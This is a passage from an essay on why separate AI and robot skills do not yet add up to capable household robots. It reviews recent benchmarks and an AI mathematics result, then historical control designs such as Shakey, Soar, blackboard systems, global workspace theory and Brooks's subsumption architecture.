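A test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a sharper divide between locomotion and handling than any of these. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in November the firm had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

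Robots may still be able to load a washing machine despite these scores. A separate program kept the humanoid balanced, so the models didn't need to know how to walk, but they had no trained policy for grasping. In tests Anthropic published in July, language models handled objects far better when a vision-language-action model produced the movements than when they controlled the robot directly. The control software also matters. Laurente-Ticong describes a trial with real robot arms in which the same model stood three bottles upright in five out of ten attempts, then in ten out of ten once it had better controls.

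### Social interaction

In text, machines have passed expert humans on at least one measure of social skill. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This fits Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument, in which communication is an old skill that evolution did little to improve.

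A program that argues in text receives the other person's messages complete and one at a time. Someone who joins four people at a dinner table has to tell from faces and voices who is annoyed, find a gap in the conversation, and notice that one guest has gone quiet. Tests of persuasion in text don't measure these skills, so a high score doesn't show that a machine has them.

Studies of robots that care for older people come a little closer. Market Business News describes a 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots used for emotional support, communication, physical help and health management. The researchers reported benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. But a robot can make people feel better without understanding them, as a cat can.

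Some robots already move among strangers every day, such as the self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport, which avoid people in their way. Avoiding people is a very small part of social interaction. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's October 2026 monograph, *Physical AI*, places social intelligence in its chapter on a future general intelligence for the physical world, alongside coping with open-ended settings. This is a laboratory's view of its own field and not a measurement, but it suggests that people who build such machines think they have not yet achieved social intelligence.

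### Mathematics, for comparison

Moravec's example from the foothills was EQP's five-week search for one proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had produced a far bigger result, a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether this could happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), it is by a wide margin the most important proof an AI model has found, if it survives further scrutiny.

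OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If a proof written in Lean compiles, every step follows from the ones before it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the code compiles and that mathematicians seem to agree the proof is correct. People outside the company have checked OpenAI's claim more thoroughly than any robot company's success rate.

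About 10,000 copies of the system worked for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work in total. NPR estimates that the computing cost $6–10 million. Human mathematicians were also close to a solution. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, believes that OpenAI had been tipped off about the approach he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs.

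Mathematicians have learned little from the result so far because the 166-page paper is nearly unreadable. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Explaining a proof to other people is part of a mathematician's job, and the machine did it badly.

Before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented proofs of other open problems. The model generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean versions. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming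 Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

These numbers come from OpenAI, and the manuscripts are less certain to be correct than the September proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Even if only the Lean-checked results turn out to be correct, a model will have settled a large number of research questions in a few months.

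### Did the water rise in the predicted order?

| Ability | Best evidence | Conditions | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way on wheels or under water | Paid food deliveries; pipe and seabed inspections | Small delivery zones; about two hours of battery under water | Feb 2026 | In commercial use |
| Walking on two legs | Humanoids climb stairs | Demonstrations, with no failure rates | Nov 2026 | Good, but not reliable on all stairs |
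| Picking and placing goods | Warehouse robots, over 99% reliable by roboticists' estimates | Setting arranged for the robot | Feb 2026 | In commercial use |
| Folding laundry | 99% of 200,000 towels accepted; 95% success on T-shirts | Company figures; only uniform items in commercial use | Feb 2026 | Simple items only |
| Inserting keys and cables | Lockbox and door opened; 99% claimed for battery cables | Familiar locks; easily reached sockets | Feb 2026 | Not yet general |
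| Persuading people in text | Better than debate champions | Text only | June 2026 | Above expert level |
| Joining a social situation in person | Older people benefited from care robots | Measures users' wellbeing, not the robot's understanding | 2025 | Open |
| Research mathematics | Navier–Stokes proof, compiled in Lean | 10,000 copies for 88 hours; poor explanation | Sept 2026 | Expert level at finding some proofs |

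Whether machines could do research mathematics before they could fold clothes depends on the standard. DYNA's robots were folding towels for paying customers months before the Navier–Stokes proof. Folding is also still ahead by success rate. Robots fold most of the T-shirts they attempt, while OpenAI's 372 groups of results amount to less than a tenth of the 4,000 problems it posed, though it published only the results it judged significant.

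But height on Moravec's map measures how good people are at a skill, so a machine has to match people to cover the land. No robot can fold whatever comes out of the dryer in any room, as nearly any adult can. Very few mathematicians settle a problem that has been open for decades. By that standard, machines matched people at mathematics first, as Moravec expected, and the gap between the two skills is wide. The average result in OpenAI's October release took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by its commercial chatbot.

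Moravec's map is less accurate for "social interaction", which combines at least two separate abilities. Machines write more persuasively than experts, but no result in text shows that they can follow what happens at a dinner party. Moravec placed all of social interaction beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination, so he would not have expected machines to master part of it while robots still struggled with keys. Machines have also mastered only parts of locomotion and hand-eye coordination, starting with tasks that tolerate error or take place in a setting someone can control, such as delivering food along known streets and moving goods between bins. Two of the rival predictors explain this uneven progress better than evolutionary age does, because steering round a room and grasping a glass are both ancient skills.

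Moravec's date for the peaks, about 2048, is more than twenty years away, and nothing so far rules it out. Holson used to think home robots were at least fifteen years off and now says at least six. By his count, Waymo's cars took fifteen years to go from driving on the road to carrying paying passengers. If household robots take as long, the good demonstrations of 2025 will lead to a dependable product around 2040.

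Moravec's earlier deadlines were too optimistic. In 1991 he expected that computing power would rise a thousandfold over the next decade, allowing robots to sense and move roughly as well as reptiles. Computing power did rise steeply in those years, but the robots took longer. Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot that trotted up stairs and recovered from hard kicks, became famous only in 2015, some fourteen years after his deadline.

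If Erdil is right about the H100, computers reached the power of a human brain in the 2020s, as Moravec expected, although a data-centre chip is not the cheap machine he described. That power has not been enough to give robots human dexterity. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks the robot's body is no longer the main obstacle either. He told Quanta that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person steers them by remote control.

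## Why do separate skills not add up to one working system?

When a person steers a robot by remote control, the person joins the separate skills. She sees a glass through the robot's camera, remembers which cupboard it belongs in and decides when to let go, so the robot only has to move. Without her, the robot's modules have to exchange that information themselves.

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch milk from a kitchen it has never entered. The errand takes about twelve steps, and each step requires one part of the system to pass information to another.

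| Step | Information needed | Passes from → to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the request | The goal: milk, brought to this person | Language → planning |
| 2. Find the kitchen | Where kitchens usually are; which doors are open | Memory, perception → planning |
| 3. Find the fridge | What fridges look like, including those behind cupboard doors | Memory → perception |
| 4. Grip the handle | The handle's position, in the arm's coordinates | Perception → action |
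| 5. Open the door | How strongly the door resists | Action → planning |
| 6. Find the milk | One of the two white cartons is oat drink | Perception, memory → planning |
| 7. Move the juice in front of it | An extra step that the plan did not contain | Planning → action |
| 8. Grasp the carton | Its shape, and how easily cardboard crushes | Perception, memory → action |
| 9. Lift it out | It weighs almost nothing, so it may be empty | Action → planning |
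| 10. Put the juice back and shut the door | The juice is on the counter and the door is open | Memory → planning |
| 11. Carry the milk back | The route, and the dog now lying across it | Memory, perception → planning |
| 12. Hand it over | The person has hold of the carton | Perception → action |

The errand can fail even if every skill in the table works perfectly. If the carton's weight never reaches the planner, the robot will deliver an empty carton. The integration problem is to get each result to the part that needs it, in time and in a usable form, and to choose the next step based on those results.

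### What Shakey's builders had overlooked

Engineers met this problem as soon as they gave one robot several abilities. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, from 1966 to 1972. According to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), the robot's builders wanted a test bed for integrating all the subfields of AI, so they kept the robot and its surroundings simple. Shakey had no arm, and it operated in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks, which the team painted so that the camera could pick out their edges.

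The first complete version of the robot, from 1969, obeyed simple typed commands in English, such as an instruction to push three objects together. Raphael (1972), one of its builders, explained in the lecture *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* that assembling the robot exposed weaknesses in the individual parts, as one would expect. It also showed that the robot needed a way to represent data across the whole system and an "executive", or controller, to monitor its progress. Researchers had overlooked both needs while they studied the parts separately.

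Shakey had three descriptions of the same room. It stored camera pictures as arrays of numbers, planned its routes on a grid of occupied and empty floor, and solved problems using statements in logic. The computer was too small to update all three at once, and keeping track of which ones were out of date soon became unmanageable. The controller turned each plan into a list of movements and ran through it without checking anything. A long plan therefore had almost no chance of success, even if it was essentially correct, because one small error ruined every step after it.

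The second version, finished around the start of 1972, addressed both needs. It kept its main model of the world in a single set of logical statements, which every program that moved the robot had to update. After each step, a new controller called PLANEX checked whether that step had worked and whether the next one was still necessary. If the plan was failing, it could request a new plan or help from a person. When Shakey bumped into an unknown box, a lower-level program reversed the robot, added the box to the model and planned a way round. All this worked in rooms where nothing moved except the robot. According to Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award*, a panel of roboticists later named the whole system, rather than any one part, as Shakey's main contribution.

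### Research that does not accumulate

Soon after Shakey's builders finished the second version, Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, worried about a similar gap in the study of people. He had to comment on a set of experimental psychology papers, and he thought they were excellent but could not put them together. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He doubted that another thirty years of such work would add up to a science of the mind.

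Newell thought the missing piece was the control structure, which he called "the glue". He used the programming language Fortran as an analogy. Someone who knows that Fortran can add numbers and take logarithms still can't predict what a Fortran program will do, because that depends on the order of the operations and the conditions for each. Psychologists were measuring the mind's operations without a theory of what selects them. They could therefore always invent another account of how someone had done a task, so their disputes never ended.

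Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task, instead of drawing flow diagrams of it. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it, which would force their separate studies to fit together. Or they could write a single program that takes the instructions for many small tasks and does them all, such as every task in a standard intelligence test. His best example of the second approach was a thesis on multiplying numbers such as 17 and 638 in the head. The thesis used separate small studies to time each mental operation, then used those times in a model of the whole calculation.

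Newell exempted AI from his complaint, because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. By 2006 some AI researchers were less confident. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, warned that the field had split into specialities whose researchers had little interest in each other's work, which left no place for studying how the components of intelligence interact. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, blamed this split on the growth of the field, a succession of fashionable methods, and training so hurried that newcomers often read only what their supervisors had read.

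Brachman warned of a gap in research that money and a good project might fill. More fundamentally, Sloman questioned whether work done in the separate fragments could be combined in a human-like system at all. For example, a program built to label photographs may produce nothing that a robot arm can use. Sloman suggested starting with detailed scenarios of what the finished system should do and working backwards to the milestones, which is close to Newell's advice to take on one complex task.

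The record since then gives some support to both. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA’s Impact on AI*, conclude that simply putting outstanding parts into one system does not produce intelligence. They helped to run DARPA's programmes for integrated systems, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but they also report failures, including an autonomous land vehicle and a pilot's assistant in the 1980s. DARPA had more success with a race for driverless cars over more than 130 miles of desert. In 2004 no car lasted 30 minutes, and a year later five finished. Engineers can evidently join parts quickly when a prize depends on the whole system working, at least if the system has only one job, as the winning car did.

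### Parts that describe the world differently

Shakey had trouble with three descriptions of a room, and a household robot may need many more. If every module exchanges information directly with every other, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, so ten modules need 45. If they instead use a common format through a central hub, ten interfaces are enough. An eleventh module adds ten more interfaces in the first design but only one in the second.

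The logical statements in Shakey's second version worked as a hub of this kind, but whatever passes through a hub has to fit its format. A logical statement can easily record that the carton is in the fridge, but not how the cardboard gives under the fingers. A hub that carries only finished results also prevents modules from helping each other while they work. Knowing that people often keep milk in the fridge door is most useful before the vision module has identified a half-hidden white shape. Raphael said in 1972 that perception and problem solving still needed better integration, and that his group had only begun to explore how.

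The parts of a system also need a consistent set of facts, which even perfect interfaces would not guarantee. Suppose perception places the juice on the shelf while memory has it on the counter. Both messages may arrive in the right format, but the system still needs a way to determine which is out of date. This is why Brachman, Gunning and Burke think ordinary software integration addresses the problem at the wrong level.

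### Errors that multiply

Suppose the robot does each of the twelve steps correctly 95% of the time, and that one failure ruins the errand. If failures are independent, the chance of getting the milk is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

A robot that looks good in twelve separate demonstrations would therefore fail at nearly half its errands. Shakey's first version, which never checked its progress, had this problem.

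Now add a controller that notices 80% of failures and retries the step once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988, or 98.8%,

and the whole errand with probability 0.988¹², or about 87%. Halving the failure rate of every skill, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the total only to 74%. On these numbers, a controller that catches most mistakes is worth more than a large improvement in all the skills at once.

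The calculation overestimates how much the controller helps, since it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the robot missed the handle because it can't see chrome, it will probably miss again. If retries work only half the time, the overall success rate drops to 69%. The robot also can't retry after some failures, such as dropping an open carton.

### Finding the part to blame

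If the robot's hand closes on air beside the carton, the camera module may have misjudged the distance, the arm may have stopped short, or the carton may have moved since the last camera image. The failure looks the same in each case. The hand can also miss when no part is faulty. If the camera and the arm are each allowed an error of 1 centimetre, both can pass their own tests and still put the hand 2 centimetres off when their errors point the same way, which is more than a gripper with a tolerance of 1.5 centimetres can handle.

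Engineers can look for the weak part of a system by replacing parts with something they know works. Remote control is one such test, but it can rule out only the body, so the fault could still be in any other part. With ten modules, it takes ten sets of trials to replace each one alone, 45 more to replace every pair, and 1,023 in total to cover every combination.

Good error correction makes it harder to find the part that caused a failure. When one of Shakey's lower-level programs detected and fixed its own mistake, PLANEX received no record of it. That was sensible for finishing the job, but it hid evidence that a designer would need to improve the robot. A robot that learns from its failures has the same difficulty, because it may adjust its arm when the camera was wrong and so make a good part worse.

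### The frame problem

Checks and interfaces help only if the system can tell which information matters. The difficulty of telling this first appeared as a minor technical problem in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Shakey's first problem solver worked this way, and Raphael illustrates the difficulty using the example of a robot that has to shut a window.

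A robot at point A has to shut an open window at point B. Its program has a rule that going to B puts the robot at B, and another that a robot beside an open window can shut it. The program still can't prove that the plan works, because moving the robot puts the world in a new state, and nothing in the rules implies that the window is still open. People know that walking across a room doesn't close windows, but the program needs a separate rule for it. With 20 actions and 100 properties, such a program may need up to 2,000 rules, nearly all of them for properties that an action leaves unchanged. The *frame problem* is how to represent the effects of actions without writing out all these non-effects.

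Shakey's second version avoided most of the extra rules. Its planner, STRIPS, listed the facts that each action added and deleted, and treated everything else as unchanged. Logicians later found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how anyone can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections to computational models of the mind as only superficially related to the original problem. The two are connected, though. The lists in STRIPS worked because programmers had decided beforehand which changes mattered in Shakey's rooms, and nobody has done that for a stranger's kitchen. Raphael (1970), *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving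 Systems*, by one of Shakey's builders, had already described the problem broadly as the difficulty of maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some mental systems, which he called modules, are fast because they use very little of what a person knows. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends still look unequal after a person measures them, because vision does not use the measurement. Deciding what to believe is different, because any fact a person knows may be relevant to any question.

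If the robot finds milk that is within its date, but a neighbour mentioned a power cut two days ago, the milk may still have gone off. The robot would not find the power cut among its facts about milk, and a rule to consider power cuts when fetching milk would not help with the next surprise. If the designer limits the facts that the robot may consider, the limit will sometimes exclude the one that matters, but without a limit the search takes too long. A robot that knew a million facts and took a thousandth of a second to check each would need 17 minutes for one decision. The power cut matters only in combination with other facts, such as that fridges run on electricity, so the robot would also have to check combinations, and checking every pair would take about 16 years.

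Common sense is therefore a poor candidate for a single module. A module receives only selected information through its interface, so some other part would have to decide that the neighbour's remark was worth sending, and that decision already takes common sense. The contents of common sense are also varied. Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) argue in *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium* that human-like common sense needs several ways each of representing knowledge, drawing inferences and learning, and they reject the search for one unified theory.

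### Testing common sense

One response was Cyc, a project started in 1984 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, in which people entered common sense as everyday facts and rules in logical form. It used huge resources, and *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* reports that critics often attacked its unimpressive results. Even a complete collection of facts would not have answered Fodor's question, because the machine would still have to find the relevant fact when it needed it.

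Other researchers tried to measure common sense with *Winograd schemas*, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" are the demonstrators, but if "advocated" becomes "feared", "they" are the councilmen. Grammar doesn't determine who "they" are, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations. Programs still did very badly on these schemas in 2018. About a year later, language models trained further on similar problems answered more than 90% correctly.

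A program can sometimes give such answers without the knowledge a person would use. Translating "the telephone is working" and "the electrician is working" into German requires two different verbs, but a program can choose correctly just because one verb often appears near words for telephones and the other near words for people's jobs. A schema also spares the program much of the effort of deciding what is relevant, because it supplies one sentence and two possible answers. The robot in the kitchen has to pick out the relevant facts itself.

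Physical tests remove some of that help. The low scores in the MolmoSpaces-CommonSense test show how far robot policies are from combining common sense with object handling. They can't show how much of the shortfall is due to common sense, because a robot that understands what to do may still drop the object. A model can therefore score high on written questions and low on physical tasks. For example, it might correctly explain that milk spoils after a power cut, but fail to consider this when controlling a robot that is holding the carton.

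### People use shortcuts too

People have not solved Fodor's problem either. A houseguest sent for milk may forget the power cut and bring back a carton that has gone off. People mostly rely on learned shortcuts, such as looking in the fridge door, reading the date and sniffing the carton. Sniffing works especially well because it detects sour milk whatever the cause, so the guest doesn't need to remember the power cut. A robot with similar checks would not have to search through all its stored knowledge.

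Fodor's defenders can answer that choosing the right shortcut is itself a judgement of relevance. This objection would succeed if every choice required more reasoning, but a habit doesn't, since the sight of the carton is enough to prompt the sniff. The point about habits is more convincing now than it was in Fodor's time, because language models often produce a pertinent fact without searching a list of everything they have learned. Fodor's argument still works against a designer who wants to guarantee that a robot will never miss anything relevant, but it doesn't show that a robot can't do as well as a houseguest.

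The reply is weakest in unfamiliar places, where learned shortcuts are most likely to mislead. If the household keeps its milk in an unmarked jug, looking for a carton and reading the date won't help. A sensible guest would go back and ask, as Shakey's controller could already do in 1972.

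## What must a controller do, and how have designers built one?

Shakey's controller was a small program for one robot. The operating system of an ordinary computer is a far more general program that lets separate programs share the machine. It provides five services that a robot or person fetching milk also needs in some form.

| Service | In a computer | In someone fetching milk |
|---|---|---|
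| Scheduling | Programs take turns on the processor | The search for the carton waits until the fridge is open |
| Memory management | A file moves from the slow disk to fast memory when a program needs it | The place where this household keeps its milk comes to mind |
| Standard interfaces | A program sends a page to print, whatever the make of printer | The plan says "grasp the carton" and leaves out the finger joints |
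| Interruptions | A key press briefly halts the running program | The dog runs underfoot and walking stops |
| Permissions | One program can't overwrite another's memory | Imagining a throw doesn't move the arm |

The comparison with an operating system fails when someone has to judge the results. An operating system gives a program processor time even if the program is computing nonsense, and it detects only formal faults, such as a crash or an attempt to use forbidden memory. Suppose the robot's vision module labels the oat drink as milk. An operating system would pass the message on, because it has the right format, arrives on time and comes from a module with permission to send it. A controller has to recognise that the label is doubtful, perhaps because the carton is the wrong size, and have the arm turn the carton round. An operating system can leave such judgements to the person at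 the keyboard, who also decided which program to open, but a robot alone in a kitchen has nobody to make them.

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, compared the mind with a different part of the computer, its hardware. A processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next, and this fixed cycle can run any program. A *cognitive architecture* is a similarly fixed design for how a mind's memory, perception, decision and action fit together, and it is meant to serve all tasks. If it worked perfectly, they wrote, it would be invisible, because goals, knowledge and the situation would be enough to predict what a person does. People notice it in slips of the tongue, lapses of memory and the time that thinking takes. Someone building a controller on this model has to decide how much judgement to put in the fixed design and how much to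 leave to knowledge about each task.

### A shared blackboard

Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding program that Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science papers and had a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Separate specialist modules looked for syllables, words and phrases. They communicated only through a shared store, the *blackboard*, where each could post a hypothesis with a rating of how likely it was.

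Suppose a speaker asks for papers by a certain author and coughs over the name. The word specialist posts several candidates for the obscured word. The word "by" is already on the blackboard, so the grammar specialist raises the rating of the candidates that are people's names. The grammar specialist may also predict that "and" comes next, so the word specialist can check the following sound for it. A blackboard lets specialists post guesses and revise them later, unlike a hub for finished results.

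Many specialists usually have something to do at the same moment. Hearsay-II's scheduler estimated how much each pending action would help and ran the most promising one. It relied on the specialists' ratings and on formulas the designers had chosen, and didn't understand speech itself.

Hearsay-II understood about 90% of its test sentences. Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon program for the same task, reached about 95% with less computing. Its designers had combined the sounds, words and grammar in advance into one network of about 15,000 states, so the program only had to find the best path through it. Deciding at every moment which specialist to run wasted effort on a task that small and fixed. Hearsay-II's blackboard design was easier to extend, since a programmer could add a specialist without rewriting the others. Engineers later used it for jobs such as interpreting sonar signals.

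### How Soar turns indecision into a problem

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s as an architecture for many tasks and problem-solving methods. An *operator* in Soar is anything the system can choose to do, from adding two numbers to turning a robot. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply the one that Soar selects. All these rules respond to the contents of *working memory*, the small store of information the system is currently using.

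The Soar manual illustrates this with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In the manual's program, Soar may choose at random among the possible moves. A program that always did so would need 45 moves on average to build a tower that takes two. Suppose a programmer withdraws the permission to choose at random and adds rules for looking ahead. The run then goes like this:

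1. *Input.* Working memory records that each block is on the table. A rule adds that each is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it.
2. *Proposal.* Another rule proposes moving any clear block onto any other. It matches in six ways, so Soar now has six operators to choose from.
3. *Selection.* No rule prefers one move to another. Soar's fixed decision procedure finds a tie, which is one kind of *impasse*.
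4. *Substate.* Soar opens a *substate*, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. There it imagines each move and the three moves that could follow it. Of these eighteen sequences, only one builds the tower: B onto C, then A onto B.
5. *Result.* The substate produces a preference for moving B onto C. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects the move and deletes the substate.
6. *Learning.* Soar traces which facts the result depended on and turns them into a new rule. When the goal is this tower and the blocks are in this position, the rule prefers B onto C. Soar's name for this is *chunking*.
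7. *Application.* Rules for the selected move record that B is on C and no longer on the table. The note that C is clear disappears automatically, because the facts behind it have changed.
8. *Next cycle.* Soar now has three moves to choose from. It moves A onto B, and a rule recognises the finished tower and halts the program.

The next time Soar meets this problem, the learned rule supplies the preference at step 3 and there is no impasse.

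The fixed part of this controller has no more understanding than an operating system. Its decision procedure only compares preferences, so it would build the wrong tower if the rules produced preferences for that. All the judgement is in the rules. The architecture adds a way to detect when the rules haven't settled a choice, and to treat that choice as a problem to solve.

Soar breaks large jobs into smaller ones by the same method. If it selects "fetch" and has no rule that carries this out directly, it reaches an impasse, and in the substate it can choose smaller operators such as finding the object and going to it. Soar can still respond to changes in its surroundings during an impasse. If someone takes away all but one of the blocks while Soar is deciding which to move, there are no longer competing proposals and the impasse ends. A substate must send motor commands through the top level,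 where rules can monitor everything the system does to the outside world.

Laird's own demonstration draws on more kinds of memory. Someone asks the agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and report when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. The spatial system rotates the image and recognises "MOM". Semantic memory, which stores facts, identifies the mother's sister, and episodic memory, which stores experiences, finds the last meeting with her. Each answer goes into working memory, where rules use it to form the next request, so no module needs information about how the others work.

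ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed as a model of human thought, has a similar cycle with tighter limits. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes its working state as a small set of buffers for the goal, retrieved memories, perception and movement. ACT-R selects one of the rules that match the buffers, and that rule changes a buffer, sends a request to a module or starts an action. Whether ACT-R retrieves a fact, and how quickly, depends on the fact's activation, which rises with recent and frequent use. Soar does not limit the number of items in working memory, as Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R's limits help it predict how long people take over a task and what they forget, which is useful in psychology but not an obvious advantage in a robot.

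### Competing to be heard

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory* as an account of consciousness. He suggested that many specialised processes in the mind work unconsciously and in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it gains a place in a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. Engineers can use the mechanism without accepting that it explains consciousness.

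The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues built LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Decision Agent. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes LIDA as an attempt to model every aspect of cognition with one repeating cycle. In each cycle, the system forms a picture of its situation, and parts of that picture compete for attention. The system broadcasts the part with the highest activation to every module. The broadcast brings up possible actions, and the system selects one.

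Hearsay-II's blackboard held many hypotheses at once, and each specialist module responded only to those relevant to it. In a workspace, every module receives the same winning item, even if the module's designer never expected that item to be relevant. If the winning item is the sight of milk, the module that stores conversations may return the neighbour's remark about the power cut. Baars and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2005 that this makes the frame problem more manageable, because each module searches its own store and no central part has to search them all.

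The power cut still has to win the next round against the dog, the open fridge door and anything else that is active. A bright light may raise activation more than an important fact does, so someone has to design or train the system to make important items highly active. The workspace distributes the message, but the activations determine which message it distributes, much as Soar's rules determine its choices.

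Franklin's group had already built an earlier version, IDA, which exchanged emails with US Navy sailors to agree on their next postings, weighing their wishes against the Navy's needs and rules. LIDA added several kinds of learning to this design, but its developers implemented only parts of the model in software.

### What the architectures came to share

In 2017 Laird and two colleagues set out what Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture, Sigma, had in common. They called it a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory connected to perception, movement and two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts and experiences. The modules run in parallel, but on each cycle the system selects only one deliberate act, which may be a movement or an internal step such as a request to memory. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds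 in people. Planning and understanding language come from many cycles in a row, using whatever knowledge the system has, rather than from separate modules.

Other architectures share parts of this design. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) found that almost all of them store skills, facts or both in long-term memory. But the agreement among the three main architectures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they weren't developed independently. Rosenbloom helped create Soar before he built Sigma, and Newell influenced the whole group. The Common Model also lists only parts and connections, not what knowledge a system needs to tell milk from oat drink or how to get it.

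### Robots and minds without a central controller

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought such designs began in the wrong place. From the mid-1980s he built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and able to run without waiting for a central model of the world. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, the next might make it wander, and a third might send it toward distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles. Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture*.

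One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. When Herbert spotted a can on a desk, one behaviour turned the robot to face it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's behaviours started when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed when something came between them. Each behaviour reacted to what the others had done in the world, so Herbert, unlike Shakey, had no internal description of the room to keep up to date.

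Brooks showed that a robot could move quickly among people and furniture without Shakey's specially prepared rooms or lengthy planning. iRobot, a company he co-founded, later sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whose early models also relied on simple reactions instead of a map. But the approach works best when the robot can sense everything it needs to know about. It doesn't respond to milk behind a closed fridge door, or to juice that it left on the counter a minute ago and can no longer sense. Herbert's designers had built its one goal, collecting cans, into its behaviours, so they would have had to rewire it to fetch anything else.

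Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer also at MIT, rejected a central controller for a different reason. If one part of the mind understood everything the others did, a theory would still have to explain how that part worked. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent. Builder, a child's agent for building towers, only switches on other agents, which start the tower, add blocks and finish it. The agent that adds blocks relies in turn on agents that find, grasp and place a block. If an agent's subordinates stay in conflict for too long, that agent loses strength against its rivals. So if the agents for building and knocking down towers stay in conflict, the agent above them, which handles playing with blocks, weakens, and the child may stop playing and go to eat.

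This resolves a conflict without needing an arbiter that understands it. Minsky covered much more of the mind than Brooks did, including memory, language and humour, but his book presents a theory, not a working program. He gave no measurements of how the society would perform on a whole task, and his rule for resolving conflicts doesn't ensure that the more important activity takes priority.

Brooks's and Minsky's objections work against a controller that has to understand everything, but they apply less to Soar, whose decision procedure doesn't depend on understanding anything. Their own designs also include a process for selecting which skill acts next. Brooks's wiring gives some layers priority, and Minsky's agents gain and lose strength. Soar differs by bringing the relevant information together in one working memory before it chooses, while Brooks and Minsky doubted that the information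 needs to be in one place. Herbert is good evidence that some jobs don't require this. An errand that depends on a remark from two days ago does seem to require a memory that several skills can use, though that memory need not be inside a central controller.

### LeCun's configurator

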